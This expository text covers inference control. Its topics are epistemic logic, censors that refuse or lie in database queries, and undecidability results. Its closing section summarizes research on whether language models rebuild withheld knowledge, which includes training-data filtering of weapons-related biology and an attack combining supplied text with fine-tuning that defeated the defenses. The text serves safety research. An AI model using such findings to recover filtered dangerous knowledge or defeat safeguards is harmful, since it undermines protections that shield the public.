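Sharing in Dong's logic also has a direction. When Ana tells Ben what she knows, only Ben's knowledge grows, though he can then pass the information on. A designer can therefore let both recipients of the server's tables report to a supervisor who is permitted to know *v*, while barring any messages back. Such a rule needs separate permissions for knowing a fact and for sharing it, which Dong also distinguishes.

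A fact about who knows what can become false when someone shares it. Suppose Ana knows that Smith is the thief and that Ben doesn't know it. If she tells Ben exactly this, the second half stops being true. Dong's results about passing knowledge on intact therefore cover only statements that aren't about who knows what.

### Knowers who see every consequence

All these definitions assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that a knower sees everything that follows from what it knows. If a person knows whatever is true in every world they consider possible, they also know all the consequences of what they know, because those consequences are true in the same worlds.

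Antignac and Le Métayer (2014), in *Privacy Architectures*, point out that the assumption gives absurd results for hash functions. Someone who knew the hash of a value would also know the value, even though engineers use hashes to hide values. They attribute the problem to the fact that the logic ignores limits on computing power.

Suppose a recipient can compute a million hashes per second. If the hidden value is one of 10,000 user names, trying them all takes a hundredth of a second. If it is a random 128-bit string, trying every possibility would take about eleven trillion years, even at a billion billion hashes per second. If no two candidates have the same hash, the hash determines the value in both cases, and a perfect reasoner would know it. Only the user name is a *feasible inference*, one the knower can carry out with the time and ability it has.

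### Awareness

One repair, by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, distinguishes *implicit knowledge*, which includes everything that follows from what a person knows, from *explicit knowledge*, the part of it that the person is aware of. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a woman reading a cookbook. She knows the color of her smartphone but is not thinking about it, and the knowledge becomes available when somebody asks.

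Kubono and Tojo also found a flaw in Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit knowledge. A student is asked on a geometry exam whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. She has learned the facts needed to prove that it is, but she has forgotten the rule for exterior angles and gets stuck halfway through the proof. Her implicit knowledge includes all consequences of what she has learned, so it includes the answer. The question has also made her aware of the statement that the angle is 30 degrees. By the definition, she therefore knows this explicitly, although she can't derive it.

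In the corrected version, a student cannot distinguish between worlds that differ only in things she is unaware of. The stuck student is unaware of an intermediate step, so the actual world looks the same to her as one in which that step is false. From that second world, she can't rule out a world in which the angle isn't 30 degrees. Explicit knowledge now requires the answer to be true in every world she can reach this way, so she doesn't explicitly know that the angle is 30 degrees.

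A region that relies on unawareness is fragile because the designer may have to mention what is off limits. A published list of forbidden questions draws attention to them, just as asking about the smartphone does. Lack of awareness also doesn't explain some kinds of ignorance. In another of Kubono and Tojo's examples, a chess player knows all the rules but misses an available checkmate. Pointing out the relevant possibilities might not help, since there are too many lines of play to search.

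### Algorithmic knowledge

A second repair deals with this more directly by giving each knower its own rules of inference. Something is *algorithmic knowledge* for a knower only if those rules produce it. In *Privacy by Design* (Antignac and Le Métayer, 2014), one rule lets a knower accept a statement from a source it trusts. Another lets it infer from two equal hashes that the original values are equal. No rule leads directly from a hash to its value, so a knower can confirm a guess without being able to get the value from the hash alone.

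The definition of an inference-closed region already has room for this, since Cn stands for whatever the knower's rules yield.

However, these rules apply regardless of how many steps an inference takes. A knower with a list of user names can find the hidden name by hashing each one and comparing the results with the hash it was given. The same procedure would find the 128-bit string. The designer has to judge separately which of these searches a real knower could finish.

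### Theorems and keys

In mathematics, permitted facts that include the axioms already entail every theorem that follows from them, because a theorem is true in every situation in which the axioms are true. A region that contains a theorem therefore cannot be closed against a perfect reasoner who knows the axioms, and only the difficulty of finding a proof protects it from other reasoners.

Digital signatures rely on the same kind of protection. The owner of a pair of keys signs messages with the private key, and everyone else checks the signatures with the public key. The public key contains enough information to forge signatures, but the calculation should take far too long. By contrast, if Shamir's method divides a secret so that three pieces are needed to recover it, no amount of computing will recover it from two, because every possible secret still fits them.

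The protection from difficulty weakened considerably in 2026. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK, a signature scheme that an international team designed to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had come through two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

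For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme. Its designers could restore the original security by doubling the size of the keys, but the scheme would then lose many of the advantages that made it attractive.

The same model improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both parties share one key. The new attack is at least 200 times faster than the previous one, but it is still completely impractical and does not break the full cipher. The model's first runs ended with reports that there was nothing to find, and it made progress only after a researcher sent a few short messages telling it to look for new ideas. A designer who tests a region by asking a model to break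 it could easily stop at such reports and conclude that the inference is infeasible.

### A third of the best-known problems

Mathematics offers a broader measure, because mathematicians keep track of open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked these problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, during a wave of results from AI systems. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859.

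Everyone had access to the axioms the whole time. Experts had also studied these problems far more than they will ever study a typical forbidden region, so if specialists have failed to draw a conclusion for many years, that is now poor evidence that an AI system can't draw it.

Some of the results took little effort. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave one internal model about 4,000 problems in October, usually with a single prompt for each. The model produced 372 families of results, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. Most of the problems remained unsolved, so difficulty still protects a great deal. But it was hard to predict which problems the model would solve, and a designer who relies on difficulty needs to know that in advance.

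Difficulty also protects a conclusion only until somebody reaches it and tells others. People can read proofs they could never have found, so what someone can learn depends on the best reasoner whose results they can obtain. Passing results on can be slow. Anthropic's model found its attack on the weakened AES in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

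### Secrets that have to last

On December 2, 2026, US cybersecurity agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems currently in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt newer algorithms quickly.

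Stronger encryption is urgent because some of the relevant inferences will take place years from now. The National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Stronger encryption will protect messages sent after the change, but not those an adversary has already copied. A copied message stays secret only if no one who can get hold of the copy learns to break the old encryption while the contents still matter.

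## Checking and enforcing a closed region

A single test of all the permitted facts can show whether a region leaks, but the region's designer also has limited reasoning power and may be unable to carry it out. Depending on the facts and rules, the test may take a fraction of a second, or there may be no algorithm for it.

### From fast tests to impossible ones

Checking is easiest when the rules are a list of dependencies such as RANK → SALARY. With 100 attributes and 1,000 dependencies, the attribute closure procedure needs at most 100 passes, or 100,000 checks, which a computer finishes almost at once. The same procedure works for rules of the form "if A and B, then C".

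Testing is much harder when the permitted facts can use "or" and "not" freely. A single alternative world shows that such facts do not entail a restricted one. A computer can check a proposed world quickly, but finding one may take far longer because 100 statements have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Deciding whether such statements entail another is *coNP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input), and most researchers believe none exists. Still, programs called SAT solvers settle many large cases quickly.

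For first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there is", Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one fact follows from others. A designer can still search for leaks with a proof procedure such as resolution, which will eventually prove the restricted fact if the region leaks. If the region is closed, the search may run forever, and the designer can't tell whether a longer search would find a leak.

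### Inferring what a forbidden program would return

More specialized problems can be undecidable too. Ishihara, Morita and colleagues studied object-oriented databases in *An Equational Logic Based Approach to the Security Problem against Inference Attacks* (2006). Users of these databases get information only by running small programs called methods, and an administrator decides which methods each user may run.

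In one example, the method *computer* returns the machine that an employee uses, and *location* returns the room where a machine stands. A third method, *office*, finds an employee's room by running *location* on the result of *computer*. The layout of the network is secret, so a user may run *computer* and *office* but not *location*. The user learns that John uses the machine "mars" and that his office is A626. Knowing how *office* works, the user can infer that mars is in A626.

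The inference does not work in reverse. A user who may run *location* and *office* can learn that mars and John are both in A626, but cannot conclude that John uses mars, because he might use another machine in the same room.

Ishihara and colleagues assume that users know how their permitted methods work and what results they return, and that users reason only by substituting equals for equals. A query is secure if a user could not infer its result in any possible database. Even with reasoning this simple, no algorithm can decide, for every query and database design, whether the query is secure.

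The proof uses a puzzle about pairs of strings:

| Pair | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 2 | 00 | 100 |
| 3 | 11 | 011 |

The player must choose a sequence of pairs, starting with pair 1 and repeating pairs if necessary, so that joining the first strings gives the same result as joining the second strings. Here the sequence 1, 3, 2 works, because both sides give 1011100. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every puzzle of this kind, whether it has a solution. Ishihara and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a database design and a query, so that the query is insecure exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A general test for security would therefore decide whether each puzzle has a solution, so no such test can exist.

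### Which views determine a query

The other result, which Gogacz and Marcinkowski proved in *The Hunt for a Red Spider*, is that no algorithm can decide whether conjunctive views (the permitted queries) determine another conjunctive query. Their proof covers the "unrestricted" version of the problem, which allows infinite databases. A later paper, *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm*, proved the same for finite databases.

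The difference matters to a designer because a search can only confirm determinacy in the unrestricted version and only refute it in the finite version. Unrestricted determinacy is first-order entailment, so a search through proofs will eventually confirm that the views determine the query if they do. In the finite version, a search through pairs of databases will eventually find two that agree on the views but not on the query, if any exist. *Red Spider Meets a Rainworm* also constructs views that determine a query in all finite databases but not in infinite ones. For such views, a designer who found an infinite counterexample would wrongly conclude that the secret was safe in a real, finite database.

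Some restricted versions of the problem are decidable. In *Can One Escape Red Chains?*, Głuch, Marcinkowski and Ostropolski-Nalewaja (2018) list several, including views that each return single items instead of pairs, and queries about fixed paths, such as routes of three, four and five links. They also prove that the problem is undecidable for regular path queries, which can describe paths of varying length, such as any number of train journeys followed by one bus journey.

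### Tests that forbid too much

These results rule out a test that is right in every case, but a designer can use a test whose only errors are false alarms. Designers usually replace the knower's real rules of inference, Cn, with stronger rules, Cn⁺, that yield everything Cn yields and whose results are easier to compute. If Cn⁺ yields nothing inside the region from the permitted facts and background knowledge, then neither does Cn, so the region is closed. If Cn⁺ yields something inside the region, the region may or may not leak.

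Ishihara and colleagues build such a test by reasoning about classes of objects rather than individual objects. The test records only that running *computer* on an employee gives some machine, not that John uses mars. It always ends because there are finitely many classes.

The test can also give false alarms. Suppose a user is allowed to look up the supervisor of any ordinary employee, and the computer of any ordinary employee but not of a manager. Supervisors are always managers, so the user cannot combine the two lookups to find a supervisor's computer. But if the test has established only that a supervisor is either an ordinary employee or a manager, it will report a possible leak. An administrator who acts on the report will withdraw a harmless permission.

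The class-based test gives no false alarms for *linear* designs and queries, in which no method or query uses the same input twice. The test is then exact, so the problem is decidable.

A test that overestimates what the recipient can infer will block some harmless information. But its approval of a region can be trusted if the designer has described the recipient's knowledge correctly, unlike approval from the expert systems that Rowe criticized.

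### A censor with a log

If a region is not closed, something has to keep track of what each recipient has already learned. *Controlled query evaluation*, which goes back to work by Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet in 1983, does this with three components. A *policy* lists the restricted facts, a *log* records the answers so far, and a *censor* decides what the recipient may be told next. For each question, the simplest kind of censor

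1. works out the true answer,
2. adds it provisionally to the log and the background knowledge,
3. tests whether they now entail any restricted fact, and
4. gives the answer and keeps it in the log if they do not, or distorts the answer if they do.

*No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy* (Studer, 2020) describes two ways a system can distort an answer, by refusing to give one or by lying.

Step 3 is the same entailment test as before, so it can be fast, slow or impossible depending on the logic. It also takes longer as the log grows. *A Conceptual Framework for Secrecy-preserving Reasoning in Knowledge Bases*, by Tao, Slutzki and Honavar, therefore proposes computing an *envelope* in advance. This is a set of protected facts containing the secrets and enough other facts to keep them safe. The system can then answer any question whose answer is outside the envelope, and it updates the envelope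 as needed. Finding the smallest envelope is NP-hard in general, so Tao and colleagues settle for one from which no fact can be removed without putting a secret at risk. A different set of facts may still form a smaller envelope.

Their system also accounts for recipients who share answers with each other. A diagram records who passes answers to whom. Before answering someone, the system checks what that person may have heard from others and what the answer could reveal to anyone they tell.

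### Why the order of questions matters

In the server log example, *c* (Nora's number is 17) and *e* (number 17 visited the hospital's website) together entail the restricted fact *v* (Nora visited it). A recipient can learn either *c* or *e*, whichever they ask about first, and the censor must then protect the other. If the recipient first asks whether *c* and *e* are both true or both false, they learn that the two match, and the censor must then protect both.

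These are the three largest sets of permitted truths found earlier. The recipient's first question now determines which one applies, so the designer doesn't have to choose. This is convenient if recipients know what they need, but an idle first question can permanently prevent them from getting a more useful answer.

An *optimal censor* is one that could not disclose anything more without breaking the policy. In *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies*, Cuenca Grau, Kharlamov and colleagues (2015) look for optimal censors because a censor that only has to keep secrets may restrict users far more than necessary. There are often several optimal censors. In an example from *Controlled query evaluation in description logics through consistent query answering* (Cima, Lembo and colleagues, 2024), employee 01 is called John and earns 2,000, and the policy forbids disclosing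 an employee's name and salary together. One optimal censor discloses the name, and another discloses the salary.

Choosing one optimal censor may be arbitrary or unfair, so Cima and colleagues propose that a system disclose only what every optimal censor would disclose. The answers then don't depend on the order of the questions, but nobody can learn employee 01's name or salary. The system can still disclose that someone is called John and that someone earns 2,000, because neither statement connects a name with a salary.

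### What a refusal reveals

If a censor refuses to answer only when the answer would disclose a secret, each refusal reveals that there is a secret. In an example from Aucher and colleagues, a system refuses to answer only about secret agents, so a refusal to answer about someone reveals that the person is an agent.

The simple censor can reveal a restricted fact by refusing to answer. Suppose the recipient of the server log knows how the censor works, has already learned *c*, and now asks about *e*. If *e* is true, the censor refuses, because "yes" would reveal *v*. If *e* is false, the censor says "no", which reveals nothing restricted. The recipient can therefore infer from a refusal that *e* is true, and *v* follows. The answers in the log do not entail *v* unless the refusal is counted as one of them.

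A better censor refuses whenever any possible answer would reveal a restricted fact, even if the true answer would not. In the example, it refuses to answer the question about *e* regardless of whether *e* is true. The recipient could have predicted this refusal from the policy and the earlier answers, so it gives them no new information. However, the censor also withholds the harmless "no" when *e* is false.

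Studer's definitions show that a censor cannot avoid this drawback without lying. A censor is *truthful* if it never lies, *effective* if its answers never entail a secret, and *minimally invasive* if it distorts an answer only when the true one would lead to a leak or a contradiction. It is *repudiating* if a database containing no secrets could always have produced the same answers. No truthful censor can have all three of the other properties. If someone asks directly about a secret that is in the database, a truthful and effective censor must refuse to answer. If the secret is not in the database, a minimally invasive censor must answer. A refusal therefore shows that the secret is in the database, so the censor is not repudiating.

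*CQE in Description Logics Through Instance Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a similar standard called *indistinguishability*. Under this standard, a system protects its secrets if, for every database, there is another that complies with the policy and gives the user the same answer to every question. This is stricter than requiring only that the answers be consistent with such a database, because that database must also produce the same refusals.

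Systems that disclose only what all optimal censors allow can fail by this standard. Suppose somebody asks whether employee 01 is called John or earns 2,000. Each optimal censor discloses one of these facts, so all of them support a "yes". But the system will not confirm either fact separately, because one of the censors hides it. If only one of the facts were in the database, the system would have nothing to hide and would confirm that fact. Together, the answers therefore reveal that both facts are true.

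In *Controlled Query Evaluation in DL-Lite through Epistemic Protection Policies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues study this difference for databases with simple background rules. Disclosing what every optimal censor supports is safe if users can ask only conjunctive questions, but not if they can also use "or". A stricter method is safe in both cases. It lists the conjunctive statements that all the optimal censors disclose and answers every question from that list alone. The list contains neither employee 01's name nor their salary, so the system no longer answers "yes" to the question that combines them.

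### Saying "unknown"

Tao and colleagues' system answers "Unknown" both when it is protecting a secret and when it has no answer, so a recipient can't tell the two apart. They describe this as feigning ignorance without lying. Studer counts the same response as a lie, because in Studer's framework "unknown" means that the answer does not follow from the database. The disagreement is about what "Unknown" means. The response is not a lie if the system announces that "Unknown" may also mean "protected".

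The method works only if the recipient believes the database might lack the answer. A payroll office has to know what it pays its staff, so an employee who asks for a colleague's salary and hears "Unknown" will realize the office is withholding the figure. Tao and colleagues' framework cannot represent a recipient who knows that part of a database is complete.

### Lying

A censor that lies can answer "no" to the question about *e* whether or not *e* is true. Because the answer is the same in both cases, the recipient learns nothing about *e* from it, even if they know how the censor works. The censor's later answers must be consistent with that "no". If it later reports how many visits to the hospital's website the log shows, it has to leave out Nora's.

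Lying can also fail where refusing works. Suppose a company's staff know that either Ana or Dev wrote a complaint, and the policy protects both "Ana wrote it" and "Dev wrote it". Someone asks whether Dev wrote it. "Yes" would disclose one protected statement and "no" would imply the other, so a censor that must answer yes or no has no safe response. To avoid this, a censor that can lie but not refuse must also keep recipients from learning that at least one of the secrets is true, which the staff in this example already know.

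Joachim Biskup and Piero Bonatti studied censors that combine lying and refusal. Such a censor lies if the true answer would reveal a secret but the false one would not, and refuses only if both would. The table compares how the four kinds of censor respond to the two questions. The recipient who asks the first question has already learned *c*.

| Kind of censor | Is *e* true? (when it is) | Is *e* true? (when it isn't) | Did Dev write the complaint? |
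|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses if the true answer would leak | refuses | "no" | refuses |
| Refuses if any possible answer would leak | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Only lies | "no" | "no" | no safe response |
| Lies, or refuses if both answers would leak | "no" | "no" | refuses |

Only the first censor leaks on the question about *e*, because only its response depends on whether *e* is true.

The combined method refuses less often than the purely refusing one, but it sometimes gives false answers instead. A recipient who knows about the lies can't trust a "no" to any question of this kind, even when it is true. A recipient who doesn't know about them may act on false information, which would be unacceptable if, for example, a doctor were asking about a patient's allergies. A publisher of statistics or a medical database will therefore usually have to refuse more often than strictly necessary.

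### When some of the data is already public

The censors described so far apply when the recipient cannot yet infer the secret. In the 2025 IJCAI paper *Assessing the Exposure to Public Knowledge in Policy-Protected Description Logic Ontologies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues asked what an organization can do once part of its data has become public, for instance through a security breach.

Their example is a database of patients' genes. One variant may indicate cystic fibrosis, so the database classes it as sensitive, but another, linked to muscle endurance, is not. Under the policy, nobody may know that a patient has a variant unless they also know that the patient agreed to share this, and nobody may know at all that a patient has a sensitive variant. Ann has the sensitive variant, and Sam and Bob have the other one. Ann and Sam have agreed to share their data, but Bob has not.

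If Sam's variant becomes public without his consent, the public knowledge breaks the first rule, but the organization can repair this by publishing the consent. If Bob's variant becomes public, the organization can't do the same, because it has no consent from him. If Ann's variant becomes public, her consent makes no difference, because the second rule has no exceptions. Cima and colleagues call a violation a *leakage* only if no further disclosure of true information can repair it, as in Bob's and Ann's cases.

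The test for leakage resembles the procedure for attribute closure. The organization starts with the public knowledge and repeatedly adds whatever else the policy requires people to know, until there is nothing left to add. Information leaks exactly when the additions include either a contradiction, which is how the policy expresses an absolute ban, or something that does not follow from the database, such as Bob's consent.

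If there is no leakage, the organization can look for a *secure view*, a set of true statements whose publication satisfies the policy. Whether a secure view exists can depend on the language in which the statements may be written. In another example, the public knows that a certain medical record exists. The policy requires the public to know that the record belongs to some research trial, but forbids them to know which one. The organization can comply by publishing "this record is in some trial", but not by publishing a list of plain facts, because any plain fact about the record and a trial would name the trial.

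The difficulty of the two problems depends on the form of the policy. A policy is *full* if, unlike the rule about trials, it never requires people to know that some unnamed thing exists. It is *acyclic* if following its requirements and the public background rules never leads back to the starting point. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* gives an example of a cyclic policy, in which disclosing one kind of fact requires disclosing a second, which requires disclosing a third, which requires disclosing the first.

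| Policy | Testing for leakage | Finding out whether a secure list of plain facts exists |
|---|---|---|
| Any | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Full | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Acyclic | ordinary database query | NP-complete |
| Acyclic and full | ordinary database query | ordinary database query |

The results in all four rows apply to plain databases and to DL-Lite_R, a language for simple background rules such as "every disease-causing variant is sensitive". Cima and colleagues also prove the results in the first two rows for EL⊥, a language that allows several conditions in one rule.

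The NP-complete cases are hard because some requirements refer to a thing without naming it. If the organization can publish only plain facts, it must choose a specific thing to meet each of these requirements, and a choice that satisfies one rule may break another.

These results describe how the work grows as the database grows, while the policy and the background rules stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a hospital with a short policy and millions of records. The tests are feasible because the languages are much weaker than first-order logic, so a designer who needs more complicated rules can't use these tests. They also detect only inferences that follow with certainty, so they would miss a diagnosis that public data made 99% likely.

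### Classification by compilation

Laws on official secrets also cover harmless items that reveal a secret when combined. Section 1.7(e) of President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 allows U.S. officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items, but only if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the order's classification standards and that the items do not otherwise reveal.

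The three unclassified tables that together revealed a flight's purpose could qualify. The second condition excludes cases where one item reveals the association on its own, since that item would itself need protection.

Like the rule that permits sending *c* or *e* but not both, the provision restricts a combination but not its parts. An official who holds the compiled tables must protect them as classified information. The separate tables can remain unclassified, so if different offices release them to the same person, that person can compile them without handling a classified document.

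## Whether people and language models rebuild withheld knowledge

To test whether a region is closed, a designer has to know what the knower already knows and how it reasons. Nobody can write this down in full for a physicist or a language model, so researchers have withheld information from people and models and checked whether they could work it out from what remained.

Success and failure at recovering a withheld fact are both easy to misread. A person or model that succeeds may have inferred the fact or found a copy that the researchers missed. One that fails may lack the necessary premises, or may have them but not reason well enough to use them.

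### The Nth Country Experiment

From 1964 to 1967, the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory recruited three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons, and asked them for a credible design. They could use published literature but no classified information, and they had basic computing and technical support. When they described a test they wanted to run, experts at the laboratory calculated the result.

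The physicists needed about three person-years, spread over two and a half years. The laboratory's summary report is public only in heavily redacted form, but it indicates that the weapons experts judged the design credible. If they were right, secrecy had not stopped a small group of trained physicists from working out the withheld knowledge.

The experiment covered only a design on paper, not the work of obtaining materials and building a weapon. The physicists also knew from the start that such weapons work, which the original designers did not know. They were given calculated test results, while a real country would have had to produce its own. It is hard to tell from the public record how much of the design the physicists inferred and how much they found in print.

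### Thousands of hints about one city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) pointed out that deleting every statement of a dangerous fact from a language model's training data may leave indirect evidence for that fact, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. They tested whether a model could combine such evidence from many separate documents.

In their best-known task, the researchers gave Paris the meaningless name "City 50337" and wrote thousands of statements about its distance and direction from other cities. One statement put it about 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance leaves a circle of possible locations, but a few distances together identify one. Every other city mentioned was at least 2,000 km from Paris, so no single statement revealed the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is several generations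 old, which means they trained the finished model further on this smaller set of examples. They then asked the model which city City 50337 was.

They repeated this with São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using about 5,000 distance statements for each city. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. The question did not include the distance statements, and the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

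The table shows all five tasks, with results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What each training example gave | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | the distance or direction between an unnamed city and a known one | the city | right 56% of the time |
| Coins | tosses of a biased coin | the size of the bias | low accuracy, but the answers of 22 out of 24 models showed whether their coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time |
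| Functions | an input and output of an unnamed function | the formula | right for most of the simplest functions, with failures on more complicated ones |
| Mixture of functions | three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without names | which two functions out of five | poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | each hidden value | 80% average probability for the correct value |

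The parity task is a larger version of the earlier example with two coin tosses, so a reviewer could have correctly approved every training example while the model still learned most of the hidden values. The coin task also required combining many documents. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that distinguishing the two biases with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses.

These results show that a model can infer something that no training document states, but not that it can rebuild a forbidden subject. GPT-3.5 already knew a lot about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar city. It also received thousands of hints of the same kind with nothing irrelevant among them, whereas real hints would be scattered through a huge, varied collection of text. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex reasoning that a dangerous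 subject would require.

Later studies found that models infer other kinds of unstated facts. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) summarizes 2025 work by Betley and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned to choose the riskier of two options could describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that models absorb more from sources that later training data confirm than from those it contradicts. It suggests that the models infer which sources are reliable.

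### Recovering results from after the cutoff

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two families of models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They counted an answer only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's original training data ended, so the model could not have remembered it.

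The models recovered more of these later results when their training set had a higher *monofact rate*, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents. If 1,000 documents state one fact each, and 200 of the facts appear only once, the rate is 20%. The chance that the next document states a new fact is then also about 20%, according to a standard statistical estimate. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, should therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen.

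Some of those statements are true and others are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues call an unseen statement a candidate if the training data make it plausible without settling it. Suppose each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, and the model wastes a share ρ of its probability for unseen statements on implausible ones. For a well-calibrated model with plenty of training data, the expected probability it gives to true candidates lies between

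α(1 − ρ)μ and βμ,

where μ is the monofact rate. With μ at 20%, α at 10%, and β and ρ at 50%, the range is from 1% to 10%.

The same assumptions imply that if candidates are between 10% and 50% likely to be true, the model will propose between one and nine false candidates for each true one. Someone who receives this list hasn't learned the withheld fact, because the list doesn't show which candidates are true. But if they can test the candidates, their search is much shorter. An inference-closed region doesn't prevent this, since it only rules out inferences that are certain.

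### Removing a whole subject

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data come closer to the practical problem, because the filter removed a whole subject instead of one fact. They compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents about biology with possible weapons uses. Their stricter filter discarded every training document containing at least two of these terms, which was between 8% and 10% of the documents in each phase of training.

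The resulting models scored no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the subject, but kept their unrelated abilities. The questions tested related but harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was given to them. They wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts and supplied the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models performed well. An additional safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity when the subject comes up, largely prevented the models from answering correctly. However, none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined supplied text with further training on the subject.

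Filtering had therefore removed the facts but left the model able to reason with them. That ability matters for inference as well as for search tools. If a model that writes out its reasoning can derive one missing fact from general science, it can use that fact to look for the next.

The main objection to filtering is that a sufficiently capable model could rebuild the whole subject this way. The results from *Deep Ignorance* don't settle whether it could. The models were small, were not trained to follow instructions, and answered each question in one turn without extended reasoning. The filter was also deliberately too broad. Documents that mention two terms from such a list are likely to include many of the premises for the missing facts, so the models may have lacked those premises too.

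Results on medical text seem to show that filtering works better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports experiments on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a few informative words. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

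The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This gap was smaller for smaller models. But filtered models also predicted medical text better as they grew. They improved more slowly than unfiltered models, so the gap could widen even if larger filtered models knew more about the forbidden subject.

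### Chess without check

Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a withheld skill a model learns from the rest of its training data, in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. In chess, a player whose king is under attack is in check and must end the attack immediately by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its path. They trained small models only on games in which nobody was in check. These games still show how each piece moves and that players never expose their own king to attack.

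The researchers then showed the models the first check in each of about 1,500 other games. The models ranked the human player's reply above all other legal replies in 65–68% of the games. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 68–71%.

This comparison includes only legal replies, so it doesn't show whether the models had learned that a check must be answered. A stricter test used pairs of positions and compared the same two moves in both, with only one move legal in the first position and only the other legal in the second. The smallest model ranked the legal move higher in both positions for 65% of the pairs, and the largest did so for 78%, compared with 93–97% for models trained on ordinary games.

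In a related experiment, models read chess games that included checks but were not trained to predict the replies to those checks. One of these models gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. It had learned a lot about which escape was best, but much less about the need to escape.

Marosi and Antal found a simple rule for how much the remaining games contribute. Let odds(f) be the odds that a model chooses a legal escape over a move that leaves the king under attack, when it has trained on a share *f* of the examples of check. For models that predict the rest of the game equally well,

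odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

The odds for a model with some of the examples are a weighted average of the odds with all of them and the odds with none. In chess, this average predicted the results closely without adjustment. It was also fairly accurate for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 30% of the statements naming a country's capital. Several other skills required additional fitting.

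A chess model with no examples had about 13% of the odds of a model with all of them early in training, and only about 1.4% later. The gap also widened with medical text. But the amount of data needed to close the gap fell as training went on. When the researchers restored the missing examples to the most advanced chess models, the models reached a fixed standard with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, not counting a short warm-up period with none of the restored examples.

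A model can therefore score low on a skill it is close to learning. In a notation that describes molecules as lines of text, a digit marks the place where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had never trained on predicting these digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the examples were put back into training, the probability was 0.36.

The saving in data was mostly specific to the true facts. Marosi and Antal restored the names of capitals to a 7-billion-parameter model, and separately taught the same model a scrambled list that matched capitals with the wrong countries. The scrambled list took 12 times as much data to learn as the true one, compared with 1.3 times as much for an untrained model. Other text had apparently taught the model a good deal about which capital belonged to which country, though not enough for it to answer reliably.

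Researchers also tried withholding a whole subject, removing 97% of the text about the programming language Rust. The filtered model correctly predicted 52% of the Rust terms in a test, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When the researchers restored the text, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the data the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

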